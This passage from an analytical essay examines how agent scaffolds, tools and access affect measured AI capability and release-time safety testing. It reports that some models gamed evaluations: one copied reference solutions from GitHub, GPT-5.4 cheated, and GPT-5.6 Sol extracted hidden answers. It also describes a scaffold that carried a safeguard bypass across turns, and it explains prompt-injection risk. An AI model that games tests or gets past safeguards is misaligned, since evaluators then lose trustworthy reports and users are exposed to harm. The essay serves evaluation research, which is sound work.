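The assumed relationship between compute and scores matters just as much. In the worked example, ten times the compute added 10 points, so a 7-point gain was worth 5 times the compute. The same gain would be worth only 2.2 times the compute if ten times the compute added 20 points, and 10 million times if it added 1 point. A very large CEG can therefore mean that the enhancement is powerful or merely that extra training does little on that test. Davidson and colleagues had this problem with Google's Minerva, which was fine-tuned on scientific text and answered by majority vote. A straight-line fit gave the fine-tuning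 and voting together a CEG of 6 on one maths test and 1.2 million on another. They described some of these figures as implausibly high.

The models used to plot the curve can also distort it. Davidson and colleagues first estimated a CEG above 9 for step-by-step reasoning, using Google's PaLM models. The largest PaLM was trained on too little text for its size, so its extra compute improved performance less than it should have. When they repeated the calculation with better-trained models, the CEG fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, which made the estimate meaningless.

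Some enhancements have no CEG because they make a new kind of task possible. A model without a browser can't look up today's train times, however much compute went into training it, so no value of C′ exists. Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for many agent scaffolds for this reason. The unit works best for features that improve an existing ability.

One also can't simply multiply the CEGs of several features. If a code interpreter and a verifier each have a CEG of 5, together they probably have a combined CEG below 25, because both correct some of the same arithmetic errors. Davidson and colleagues expected such diminishing returns but had too little data to measure them.

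Eli and Joel later tried to turn the survey into a forecast as part of risk assessment work at SaferAI. They wanted to predict how much more capable a model would become after its release or theft, as people built better software around it. They produced only very rough estimates of the rate of improvement, and concluded that the available data were insufficient and that better forecasts would require experiments. They particularly wanted to test how well enhancements combine, and to measure dangerous capabilities directly instead of inferring them from average gains.

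### Three scaffolds on GAIA

The 2026 comparisons report points, costs and rankings instead of compute. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, all the same model. The third made the model write a complete plan before using any tools. Starace published the hypotheses in advance and gave each combination of model and scaffold three attempts at 139 questions.

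The largest effect was on Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 56% on the harder questions with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. That gap excludes attempts that ended because Anthropic's servers returned an error the client software could not read. When Starace counted those attempts as wrong answers, the gap was 14 points. Counting them as wrong penalizes the scaffold for a technical fault, but excluding them may overstate its benefit, because the fault could have occurred more often on difficult questions. GPT-5.5 varied by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones.

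In the comparison with ReAct, the tools also differed, not just the structure of the loop. Starace ran ReAct in its standard form, with a web browser but without the search tool and text editor that the other two scaffolds had. In the statistical analysis, Opus had nearly the same advantage over ReAct with either of the other scaffolds, so those two probably differed little from each other. Much of the 28-point gap may therefore come from the tools.

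Among Anthropic's models, Opus gained the most from its scaffold on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. The best scaffold also differed between models. A scaffold that planned everything first made Gemini 3.1 Pro the most accurate system on the harder questions, at 86%, and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer. With the same scaffold, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% on the easier questions, about 23 points below its best result.

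### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT used a much broader set of results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records accuracy and cost for the same models with different scaffolds. Its tests include programming, web browsing and scientific work. In the strongest cases, switching a model from HAL's general-purpose scaffold to one built for the benchmark gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The price of a fixed level of AI performance typically falls about tenfold a year, so the researchers equate such a switch with roughly two years of progress.

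The scaffold explained the scores better than the model did. Adding the scaffold's identity to a prediction based on the benchmark and the price improved the prediction more than adding the model's identity.

The usual baseline for these results was HAL's general-purpose scaffold, which requires the model to take every action by writing Python code. Gundlach and colleagues note that a baseline without tools would have made the alternatives look far better. Most of the other scaffolds ran on a single benchmark and may be too specialized to help elsewhere. The researchers call their work a first pass, and they can't separate the effects of tools, memory and prompts with their data.

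Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nearly 30,000 task attempts from the same leaderboard with a different method and did not reproduce the scaffold's lead. Across all nine benchmarks combined, they found about a 50% probability that models varied more than scaffolds in their lasting effect on success. But they found an 84% probability that changing the scaffold had more effect than changing the model on which tasks a system solved. A new scaffold can thus improve results on some tasks and worsen them on others with little change in overall success.

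Hardy and colleagues then estimated how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models. Their measure has the form

ρ = S / (S + D)

where S is the variation between models that both scaffolds detect on the same tasks, and D is the variation that comes from a particular pairing of model and scaffold or from chance. A value of 1 means that the scaffolds rank the models identically, and a value near 0 means that one ranking says almost nothing about the other. The estimates ran from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research.

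Both ends of that range are uncertain, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577 for the web-browsing test and from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. Gundlach and colleagues also found a negative correlation between two scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard. One of them was Claude Code, which appears with Claude models, so the negative correlation probably reflects a small group of similar models.

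Adding more tasks would not remove this uncertainty. Hardy and colleagues calculated that even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. Extra tasks would test the same few pairings of model and scaffold again, whereas a new scaffold would add information the leaderboard lacks. Rankings of complete systems, in which each model is tied to its scaffold, were already reliable, scoring between 0.935 and 0.994 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

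### The SWE-bench Pro gap

SWE-bench Pro tests software repair by giving an agent a real code repository and a description of a required change, then running hidden tests on the result. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks with SEAL, a standard scaffold for comparing models, and 55.4% with Claude Code. The six leading models differed by only 4.9 points when all used SEAL. A buyer who compared one model's SEAL score with another's Claude Code score could easily mistake the scaffold's effect for a better model.

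The figures come from a leaderboard kept by Morph, a software vendor, not from a controlled experiment. Zhang, Xu and colleagues collected several similar cases, some from companies describing their own products.

| Test | Model | Change to the scaffold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | From SWE-agent to xAI's own scaffold | 58.6% to 72–75% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Unnamed | New prompt, verification and supporting software | 52.8% to 66.5% |
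| Terminal-Bench 2 | GPT-5.4 | Automated redesign of the scaffold | 69.7% to 77.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Several | An added subagent for searching code | Gain of 2.1 to 2.2 points |
| Vercel's agent tasks | Unnamed | 15 tools reduced to 2 | 80% to 100% |

The last row shows that adding features does not always help. Vercel, a web development company, improved its agent by removing most of the agent's tools. Every tool adds a description to the prompt and another option that the model can choose wrongly.

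Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing three models with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of repair tasks. The minimal scaffold couldn't retry after an error or shorten a long history. The improved one could do both, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. Switching from the minimal scaffold to the full one raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the scores of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 by 8.5 points each. On the same scaffold, the best and worst models differed by only 2.5 to 5 points.

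The design favoured that outcome, because the researchers had picked models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard, which kept the differences between models small, and had left basic functions out of the weakest scaffold. The experiment is more useful for comparing how models respond to the same additions. The last step, checking and recovery, added 9 points for GLM-5.1 but only 1.5 for Kimi K2.6, which had gained more from the earlier step.

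### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found no such advantage for the best-known commercial scaffolds. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of its measurements use ReAct or METR's own scaffold, Triframe. Several copies of the model propose actions, other copies rate them, and Triframe carries out only the highest-rated one.

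In February 2026 METR compared these with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had developed for their own models. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 with Codex and Triframe. To judge whether the differences could be due to chance, it repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, while Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. The second result favors Triframe, but METR did not consider either difference statistically significant.

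METR looked for faults that might have held the commercial scaffolds back. It read runs in which they had done much worse, and corrected cases where its scoring software had rejected right answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. It also raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the time horizon.

Some failures suggested a mismatch with the test setting. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, identified the solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. METR pointed out that people usually supervise these products as they work, while its tests leave the agent alone. It also acknowledged that its connection to the two scaffolds was still rough, and that GPT-5-Codex, the version of GPT-5 trained for Codex, might have used Codex better.

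Two months later, a LessWrong forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, mistakenly said that METR had not tested Claude Code or Codex, and argued that it had therefore underestimated the best available systems since May 2025. The writers believed that much of the progress in AI programming during 2025 had come from these scaffolds. They corrected the post after a commenter pointed out that METR had already tested both. A METR employee confirmed this and added that the organisation had tried other scaffolds too. One of the writers still found the result surprising.

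They also made a complaint that matters more for interpreting the test. They argued that METR had too few long tasks, which made its uncertainty ranges too wide to separate models that clearly differed. If so, the test could also have missed a moderate benefit from Claude Code. The METR employee agreed that the ranges were wide and that there were too few long tasks, but replied that most of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks, which affects all models, so differences between models were generally still significant. The same reasoning applies to two scaffolds tested on the same tasks. METR's result rules out a dramatic advantage for these products on its tasks, but not a modest one.

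### SWE-Bench Pro V2

A larger test of coding scaffolds also found little effect on accuracy. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, many of which had rejected correct solutions or given answers away. They then ran three openly available models on the remaining 642 tasks with three scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

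| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

For the two stronger models, the choice of scaffold changed accuracy by less than 2 points. It had a larger effect on token use for Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent. GLM-5.3 used about the same number with all three scaffolds. When Dan and colleagues analysed success and failure on individual tasks, the task explained 32% of the variation, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%.

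A model that already solves 96% of the tasks can gain at most 4 percentage points from a better scaffold, so the high scores limit what this test can detect. On the 51 tasks that Dan and colleagues marked as hard, Inkling solved 21 with Pi and 32 with OpenCode, a difference of about 22 percentage points, compared with 7.5 on the full set. The number of hard tasks GLM-5.3 solved still varied by only one.

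Small changes in the total also hide changes in which tasks succeed. When GLM-5.3 ran with Pi instead of mini-swe-agent, it solved 21 tasks it had previously failed and failed 15 it had previously solved, for a net gain of six. Each combination had only one counted attempt per task, so some reversals are due to chance. The reversals fit Hardy and colleagues' finding that scaffolds affect particular tasks more than totals.

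The repairs also cast some doubt on older comparisons. While preparing the new version, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it appeared to solve. When they blocked the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. In the old version, a scaffold with better web access could have raised scores by finding the answer online. It is unknown whether this contributed to Opus 4.5's 9.5-point gain with Claude Code.

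### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline, because fixing a bad scaffold can produce a larger gain than improving one that already works well. Zhang, Xu and colleagues started with a scaffold that couldn't recover from errors. They report that on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34% with HAL's general-purpose scaffold and 68% with SWE-agent. METR compared Claude Code and Codex with scaffolds that already worked well. It used ReAct as the baseline for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5, because its early measurements suggested that these were the stronger of its two scaffolds for each model.

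The task determines which additions can help. A command line already lets a model read, search and edit files, so special tools for those jobs mostly save effort on programming tasks. These tools can't replace web search on GAIA or a memory of past moves on ARC-AGI-3. Task type doesn't explain every difference, though. A reader of the LessWrong post asked why scaffolds make a big difference on Terminal-Bench, where agents also work at a command line, but not on METR's tasks. No study has run the same scaffolds on both.

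The gain also depends on how many decisions the scaffold takes over. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, studied a data-collection test whose scaffold automatically retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Every model they ran with this scaffold produced identical data, and in the published results a script without any language model had scored 96.8, against 97.5 for Claude. When the researchers left those decisions to the model and checked the records against the true ones, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.974 out of 1 and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero. The automatic scaffold therefore added almost nothing to the strongest model's score but accounted for nearly all of the weakest model's. The weakest models failed partly because they also had to write out the full set of records themselves.

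Training a model inside one scaffold could widen the gap further. Claude models did exceptionally well with Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, which fits the idea that Anthropic develops the two together. But METR's results are evidence against a general rule. METR found no clear gain from using Claude Code with Opus 4.5, and its earlier test found no major improvement from using Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model trained for Codex.

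Chance explains some of the smaller differences. On a 50-task benchmark, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 10. Sonnet 4.5's 34-point drop is too large to attribute to chance, but a 7-point gain on the same test could easily be chance. Reporting the gap between the best and worst of several scaffolds also exaggerates the effect, because that gap can't be negative. If three scaffolds were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 3 points, the average gap would still be about 5 points. GPT-5.5's gaps of 4 and 6 points on GAIA are therefore weak evidence of a real effect. Headlines that begin with "up to" similarly report the most extreme of many results.

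The shares of variation also measure different things. Dan and colleagues explained variation in success or failure on single tasks, which depends mostly on luck and task difficulty, while Gundlach and colleagues explained variation in average scores, where much of that noise cancels out. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that scaffolds matter more than models and the 0.3% from SWE-Bench Pro V2 can therefore both be correct for their own data.

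### What a feature launch could deliver

The largest gains should come from launches that supply something a task requires, such as a connector that gives the model access to a user's own files when the questions are about them. Such a gain can span most of the scoring scale, and no amount of extra compute would match it, but it is limited to tasks that need the new tool or data.

A launch can also fix a serious weakness in the existing software, such as lost memory or missing error recovery. The experiments with deliberately weak or poorly matched scaffolds suggest gains of roughly 10 to 35 points on tasks where the weakness matters. A company can get that gain only once, and established products such as Codex and Claude Code no longer have the most obvious faults.

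For an agent that already works well, a more realistic gain from an added search tool or a better scaffold is 2 to 10 points. The code-search subagent added about 2 points, and the automated redesign for GPT-5.4 added 7. Some launches will add nothing or do harm, as Vercel's surplus tools did. Switching between competent coding scaffolds may barely change a strong model's accuracy but still cut its cost, which fell by half for Kimi K3. Users can then run more attempts or longer tasks on the same budget.

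Some of the methods with high compute-equivalent gains from 2023 are less likely to reach every user. LATS multiplied the cost of an answer by about 80, and choosing among 100 solutions multiplied it by 200. A company could offer such methods in an expensive tier or reserve them for difficult questions, but would struggle to apply them to every chat without raising prices.

None of these benchmarks measures the value of access to a user's own accounts. Their designers provide the files, websites and permissions each task requires, whereas a real user may not have been able to delegate the task at all before the feature launched. The published scores are therefore a poor guide to how much more work people will delegate through connectors, signed-in browsing and payments.

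## Whether a feature adds capability or reveals it

Two changes to the scaffold nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 while the model's weights stayed the same. Either the changes gave the system an ability it had lacked, or the model already had the ability and the first test didn't show it. The distinction matters for safety testing because, if scaffolds only reveal abilities, a developer could in principle find them all before release and would not need to test again whenever it adds a tool.

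The argument for testing only at release runs as follows:

1. A scaffold only draws out what the weights can already do.
2. Evaluators can test a model with scaffolds as good as any that people will soon use with it.
3. So a later feature launch cannot take the system beyond what the evaluators tested.

Evaluators call drawing out a model's existing capabilities "elicitation". *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, lists the usual techniques. Companies also ship most of them as features, such as better prompts, internet access and choosing the best of several answers, so an evaluator's experiment and a product launch may use nearly identical software.

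The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance in a test and the best performance the same weights could give. If scaffolds only reveal capability the model already has, every gain from a feature launch narrows that gap, and an evaluator who closes it when the model is released has already accounted for the gains from all later launches.

### What the weights cannot supply

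Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, offers some support for the first premise. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, compares it to a Formula 1 season, in which teams start with a new chassis and engine and then gain most of their extra speed from aerodynamics. The essay cites an open model, OLMoE Instruct, whose average score rose from 35 to 48 although its developers left most of the earlier training unchanged. It also notes that practice on a few thousand maths problems, with rewards for right answers, can beat training on millions of worked solutions, which would be surprising if the model were learning the maths from nothing. If even post-training mostly draws out abilities the model already has, a scaffold that leaves the weights unchanged should do no more than that.

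The same essay accepts that post-training can teach new skills and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes between making behaviours already within the model's reach more likely and expanding the set of behaviours it can reach. This distinction is often easier to make for scaffolds, because one can ask where the necessary information comes from.

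Suppose 1,000 households each paid a different amount for electricity last winter, and each asks ChatGPT in the same words what it paid. Without access to their bills, the model receives identical text each time, so it has the same chance of giving any particular figure to every household. Its chances of giving each of the 1,000 correct figures can't add up to more than 100%, so its average accuracy can't exceed 0.1%. Longer reasoning or a vote among many samples can't raise that limit, but a mail connector can, by giving the model access to the bills. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) states the general point that retrieval or a new observation moves the boundary of what a system can do, whereas extra computation works inside the existing boundary.

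On this view, "revealed" is a fair word for what happened on ARC-AGI-3, since the new settings only returned the model's own earlier reasoning to it. It is the wrong word for a connector to private files, a live account or laboratory equipment. No training run contains the result of an experiment that nobody has done. Many features do some of both. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models that searched online databases for the DNA sequences needed to design plasmids, small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. The skill of searching was in the weights, but the sequences came from the database. (At the time, the models still struggled to put the pieces in the right order.)

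Defenders of release-only testing could define "what the weights can do" to include whatever the model does with the right inputs. That definition makes the premise true, but it would require evaluators to test the model with every input and tool it might ever receive.

A more practical reply is that evaluators can use an imitation mailbox instead of a user's real one. A model that finds the right bill among 5,000 invented emails will probably find it among real ones. I think this reply is largely right about skill, provided that the evaluators thought of the tool in advance, but it covers less of the risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a deployment may acquire new tools or responsibilities after its evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete. For example, a company can increase the risk by letting an assistant send payments that it previously only drafted,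 even if the assistant's skill doesn't change.

### METR's experiment of March 2024

The second premise is that evaluators can keep up with the best scaffolds. METR tested something close to this in 2024, to see how much more a team could get out of a model with modest extra effort. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs, web research, estimation problems and two beginner-level hacking exercises. METR had not used any of these tasks while developing its agents. Each agent could spend 500,000 tokens per task, by which point its success rate had levelled off.

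METR first kept the scaffold fixed and changed the model. In a basic scaffold with two tools for running code, the GPT-4 base model completed 5% of the tasks, while the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, completed 30%. METR found this gain comparable to that from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in stages. It switched to OpenAI's own format for calling tools, then added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. In the last stage, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second network, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

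METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to raise a model's capability dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. This favours testing models only at release, because if a specialist team gains only 8 points, the next team may not gain much more.

The result is weaker support than it first appears, though. OpenAI's post-training changed the weights, so the larger gain is not evidence about feature launches. The smaller gain is imprecise because each success rate had a margin of error of ±6 points. If we treat the two rates as independent, the data are compatible with anything from no improvement to a gain of about 16 points.

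METR also listed biases in both directions. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw network, which probably inflated the effect of post-training, and it had chosen some tasks because an earlier agent could do a few of them, which may exaggerate differences between agents. In the other direction, it had limited ability to fine-tune GPT-4 and left many obvious techniques untried. The tasks also didn't focus on dangerous abilities, which OpenAI may have optimised less, leaving more room for easy gains. METR expected "substantial headroom to remain".

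METR also ran two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, on GPT-4, and both did noticeably worse than METR's own basic scaffold. An evaluator who had picked one of those agents would have underestimated GPT-4 without any sign that something was wrong.

### What testers have found since

UK AISI later found a much larger gap on SWE-bench. It compared the strongest model of the day in a simple ReAct loop with the strongest agent that used an outside developer's scaffold. The gap was largest in late 2024, when UK AISI put the increase in success from the scaffold at almost 40%. Historically, a new model tested in the simple loop had a lower success rate than people were already getting from the best agent built on the previous generation.

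The gap has since narrowed. UK AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less, whether scores are close to the benchmark's maximum, or whether scaffold builders hadn't caught up with the newest models.

UK AISI also spent two weeks improving the prompts, command-line tool and agent structure of its own scaffold. With the same model, the new scaffold scored nearly 10 points higher on cybersecurity tasks than the institute's previous best one. It needed about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised scaffold to reach a 25% success rate. So even a specialist tester's best scaffold had understated what the model could do.

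Attackers can do similar work themselves. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports that a small amount of computing power significantly improved a hacking agent, particularly in environments that reset between attempts, where a failed attempt has no lasting effect. Basic refinement of the prompt could do better than running the same agent repeatedly, so a tester who measures only the effect of repeated attempts will miss part of the threat.

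METR's later tests with Claude Code and Codex suggest the opposite. METR's preliminary estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was below one hour in Codex, against 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold. The two runs used slightly different task sets, but the gap between the estimates is large. METR still thinks minor changes to Claude Code, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, might help moderately.

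Differences in baseline again explain much of the disagreement, so whether the second premise holds depends on how much work the evaluator has put into its scaffold. METR spent years on its scaffolds, but an evaluator using a simple loop falls behind outsiders who have competed on a benchmark for months. Evaluators cannot count on better models to solve this problem, since stronger models have not proved less sensitive to their scaffolds.

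In *DCAS* (2026), a study of coding agents, every fine-tuned model did worse in at least one scaffold that its training had not included. *DCAS* warns that a score from the familiar scaffold overstates a model's general capability. Safety evaluators have more reason to worry about the opposite error, where a score from an unfamiliar scaffold understates what the model can do.

### Techniques that nobody has tried yet

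Evaluators also have to account for scaffolds that don't exist yet. In a 2024 protocol, METR gave a working standard for when to stop, which is when another team could not rapidly and predictably improve the results. If a developer's team spends a month and can't elicit much more, METR considers that moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But METR notes that the team may have been unlucky and missed a simple trick, or that general progress in building agents may later make the improvement easy.

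An evaluator's bad luck matters more when many other people are searching. Suppose any one team has a 1% chance of finding a particular trick in a month. An evaluator who works for one month will almost certainly miss it. If 50 outside teams work for six months, the chance that at least one finds it is about 95% (1 − 0.99^300). Real teams copy one another's ideas, so the true figure would be lower, but only one team has to publish the trick for everyone to be able to use it. *The Elicitation Game*, which tests elicitation methods on models with deliberately hidden abilities, notes that people have drawn latent capabilities out of real models long after release.

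Developers may also leave some of their own versions of a model untested. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies should train special versions to show how capable a model can become in a dangerous field such as bioweapon design. According to the post, only OpenAI had committed to this, and its public reports did not make clear that it was following through. A commenter objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist at release, because people keep building scaffolds for it and fine-tuning it. The author largely agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions internally and don't seem to test those either.

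Testing a version of the model trained for a dangerous task could also help assess what later features might enable, although its weights differ from those of the ordinary version. If the specialised version fails at the task, a better prompt is less likely to make the ordinary version succeed. This inference does not hold if the specialised version failed because it lacked information that a connector or a laboratory could supply.

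Outside evaluators depend partly on the developer's word here. For its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this independently, and the assurance could not cover techniques that OpenAI had yet to discover.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) says that a capability claim that omits how the tester elicited the capability "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". When METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, the model did not exceed the best public model METR had tested, but METR cautioned that it could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. Such results therefore don't show that later launches *cannot* exceed what evaluators tested. A weaker version of that claim may hold for a limited period if evaluators leave enough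 room for improvement.

### The safety margin

Under METR's 2024 protocol, an evaluator measures a model's score, adds a safety margin for gains expected before the next test, and compares the result with the level at which the developer must take precautions. The margin can cover further training, a given number of months of elicitation, or both. It should also reflect who will have the model, because people who obtain the weights can fine-tune them as well as build scaffolds.

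The time between tests has a large effect on the margin. Suppose a developer has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards once its time horizon reaches 20 hours. If horizons double every *d* months and the next test is *t* months away, the model passes only if its horizon today is below

20 / 2^(t/d) hours.

METR has used two doubling times for its trend, seven months over the longer run and four months for a more recent period. They give these limits:

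| Time until the next test | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 14.9 hours | 11.9 hours |
| 6 months | 11.0 hours | 7.1 hours |
| 12 months | 6.1 hours | 2.5 hours |

A model with a 10-hour horizon passes at either rate if the developer tests every three months. It passes only at the slower rate if the tests are six months apart, and fails at both rates if they are a year apart.

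These rates come from a succession of new models, so they probably overstate how fast a fixed model improves through software alone. A rate for fixed models would be more useful for feature launches, but SaferAI researchers tried to estimate one and found too little data.

In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and projected an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026, about five times as long. Six months of doubling every four months would have given only 7.6 hours. METR left a wider margin because it resampled its data many times and took a value near the top of the resulting projections, which allowed for errors in both the horizon and the growth rate. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using a similarly capable model internally for some time. The bound was still below 20 hours, a level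 METR considered too low for the catastrophic risks it was assessing.

Later measurements are roughly consistent with the projection. METR disqualified runs in which GPT-5.4 cheated and put the model at about 6 hours. In June 2026, two months after the projection ended, METR estimated about 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a range of 5 to 40 hours.

But those figures also show that a margin helps little when the baseline is uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes extracted hidden answers or information about hidden tests. If METR had counted such attempts as successes, its estimate of the model's time horizon would have been over 270 hours instead of 11.3. That is a difference of about 24 times from the scoring rule alone, far more than the previous year's fivefold margin. In the comments on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a METR employee had already described Claude Opus 4.6's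 horizon as too long for METR to measure accurately. More frequent testing reduces the allowance for growth, but it doesn't make the estimate accurate if the test lacks tasks that are hard enough.

A margin also works better for gradual improvement than for sudden jumps. No smooth trend would have predicted the jump in GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score after one change of scaffold. And a margin stated in hours of task length does not account for access, which can widen while the time horizon stays the same.

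### OpenAI's guidance on which scaffold to use

In May 2026 OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which advises outside evaluators to start from the claim an evaluation is meant to support and match the scaffold to it.

| Claim | Suitable scaffold | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do a certain kind of task when the tester draws out its best performance | The strongest credible setup that a capable user would reasonably use | Tools, elicitation methods, budget and cost, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for real use |
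| One system outperforms another under the same conditions | A shared scaffold, or a fixed set chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared setup, token use and cost, and known limitations |
| Safeguards withstand a realistic attack | The setup that gives the relevant attacker the strongest credible attack | The safeguards tested, the attack strategy, the scaffold and the budget |

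Testing a model only at release requires evidence of its best performance, but many published scores were designed to compare models. OpenAI cites METR's time horizons as a good example of a comparison, because METR uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of scaffolds for each batch of models. METR also uses those horizons to set upper bounds on risk, which depend on best performance, so its separate checks with Codex and other scaffolds matter.

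OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated computer networks with a scaffold that used compaction, so a tester who left compaction out would have underestimated the model. The token budget can matter as much. When UK AISI raised the limit in one such test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. In such cases, OpenAI says the report should call the score a lower bound on what the model can do.

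It also recommends reporting the expected cost per success when testers can make repeated attempts. If a model succeeds 5% of the time and each attempt costs $20, a success costs $400 on average. Many attackers could afford that, even though the model looks unreliable.

OpenAI says UK AISI used Codex to build a scaffold for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards. The scaffold carried a method of bypassing the safeguards from one turn to the next and applied it to all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI supplied. Single prompts would have tested the safeguards only against a much less determined attacker.

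OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline of its models in Codex, because users are likely to work through that interface. The company calls this a floor, and METR's results with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggest that models can perform well above it. The model's time horizon was more than twice as long in METR's own scaffold as in Codex.

The advice also asks for a record of the exact system tested, including the model, its reasoning setting, its tools, the scaffold and the safeguards. This record lets a reader compare a later launch with the original test. If the testers gave the model a browser and a command line, their results apply reasonably well to a redesigned browser but can't show how the model behaves with a payment card.

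## Risks that come from access, memory and third-party extensions

A payment card gives a model no new skill, but it makes the model's mistakes more harmful. OpenAI reported a similar contrast when it tested ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The agent did about as well as o3 on hacking challenges, and its hacking ability stayed below the level that OpenAI's safety framework calls High. Yet the company warned that hostile instructions on a web page could do more damage than in earlier products, because the agent had access to more tools at once. ChatGPT agent also had new weights, so these results don't isolate the effect of access.

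### One assistant before and after it gains access

Suppose an assistant answers questions about documents that its user uploads. The user then connects it to their email, gives it a payment method, and schedules it to check the inbox every morning and pay any bills. The model's weights and its score on every test of maths, programming or hacking stay the same.

Suppose also that the model obeys a hostile instruction in 1% of the cases where it reads one. The expected loss per year is

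H = n × p × L

where n is the number of hostile texts the model reads in a year, p is the chance that it obeys one, and L is the loss when it does. Before the change, the user might upload one hostile document a year, and the worst likely result is a misleading summary that wastes $10 of their time. H is then 1 × 0.01 × $10, or 10 cents. After the change, anyone who knows the user's address can put text in front of the model. If one hostile email arrives each week and a successful one costs $500, H is 52 × 0.01 × $500, or $260. The expected loss has grown 2,600 times while p, the only one of the three numbers that a test of the model measures, hasn't moved.

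Email access gives attackers more chances to reach the assistant, because strangers can write to it, and increases the damage a successful attack can do, because there is private mail to leak. Adding a payment method increases only the potential damage. Running the assistant on a schedule gives attackers still more chances, because it opens messages the user would have deleted unread. It also removes the person who might have noticed something odd.

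Skill and access can't be fully separated. A better model may be harder to fool, but it may also do more damage if fooled. Real attackers also reword messages that fail, so p isn't constant. Still, a developer who tests only the model will miss most of what changed in this example.

### Hostile instructions in what the system reads

A model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as a single text, and it can follow an instruction on the page as if the user had given it. Prompt injection attacks exploit this. Connectors and browsers increase the risk because they bring in text that neither the user nor the developer wrote.

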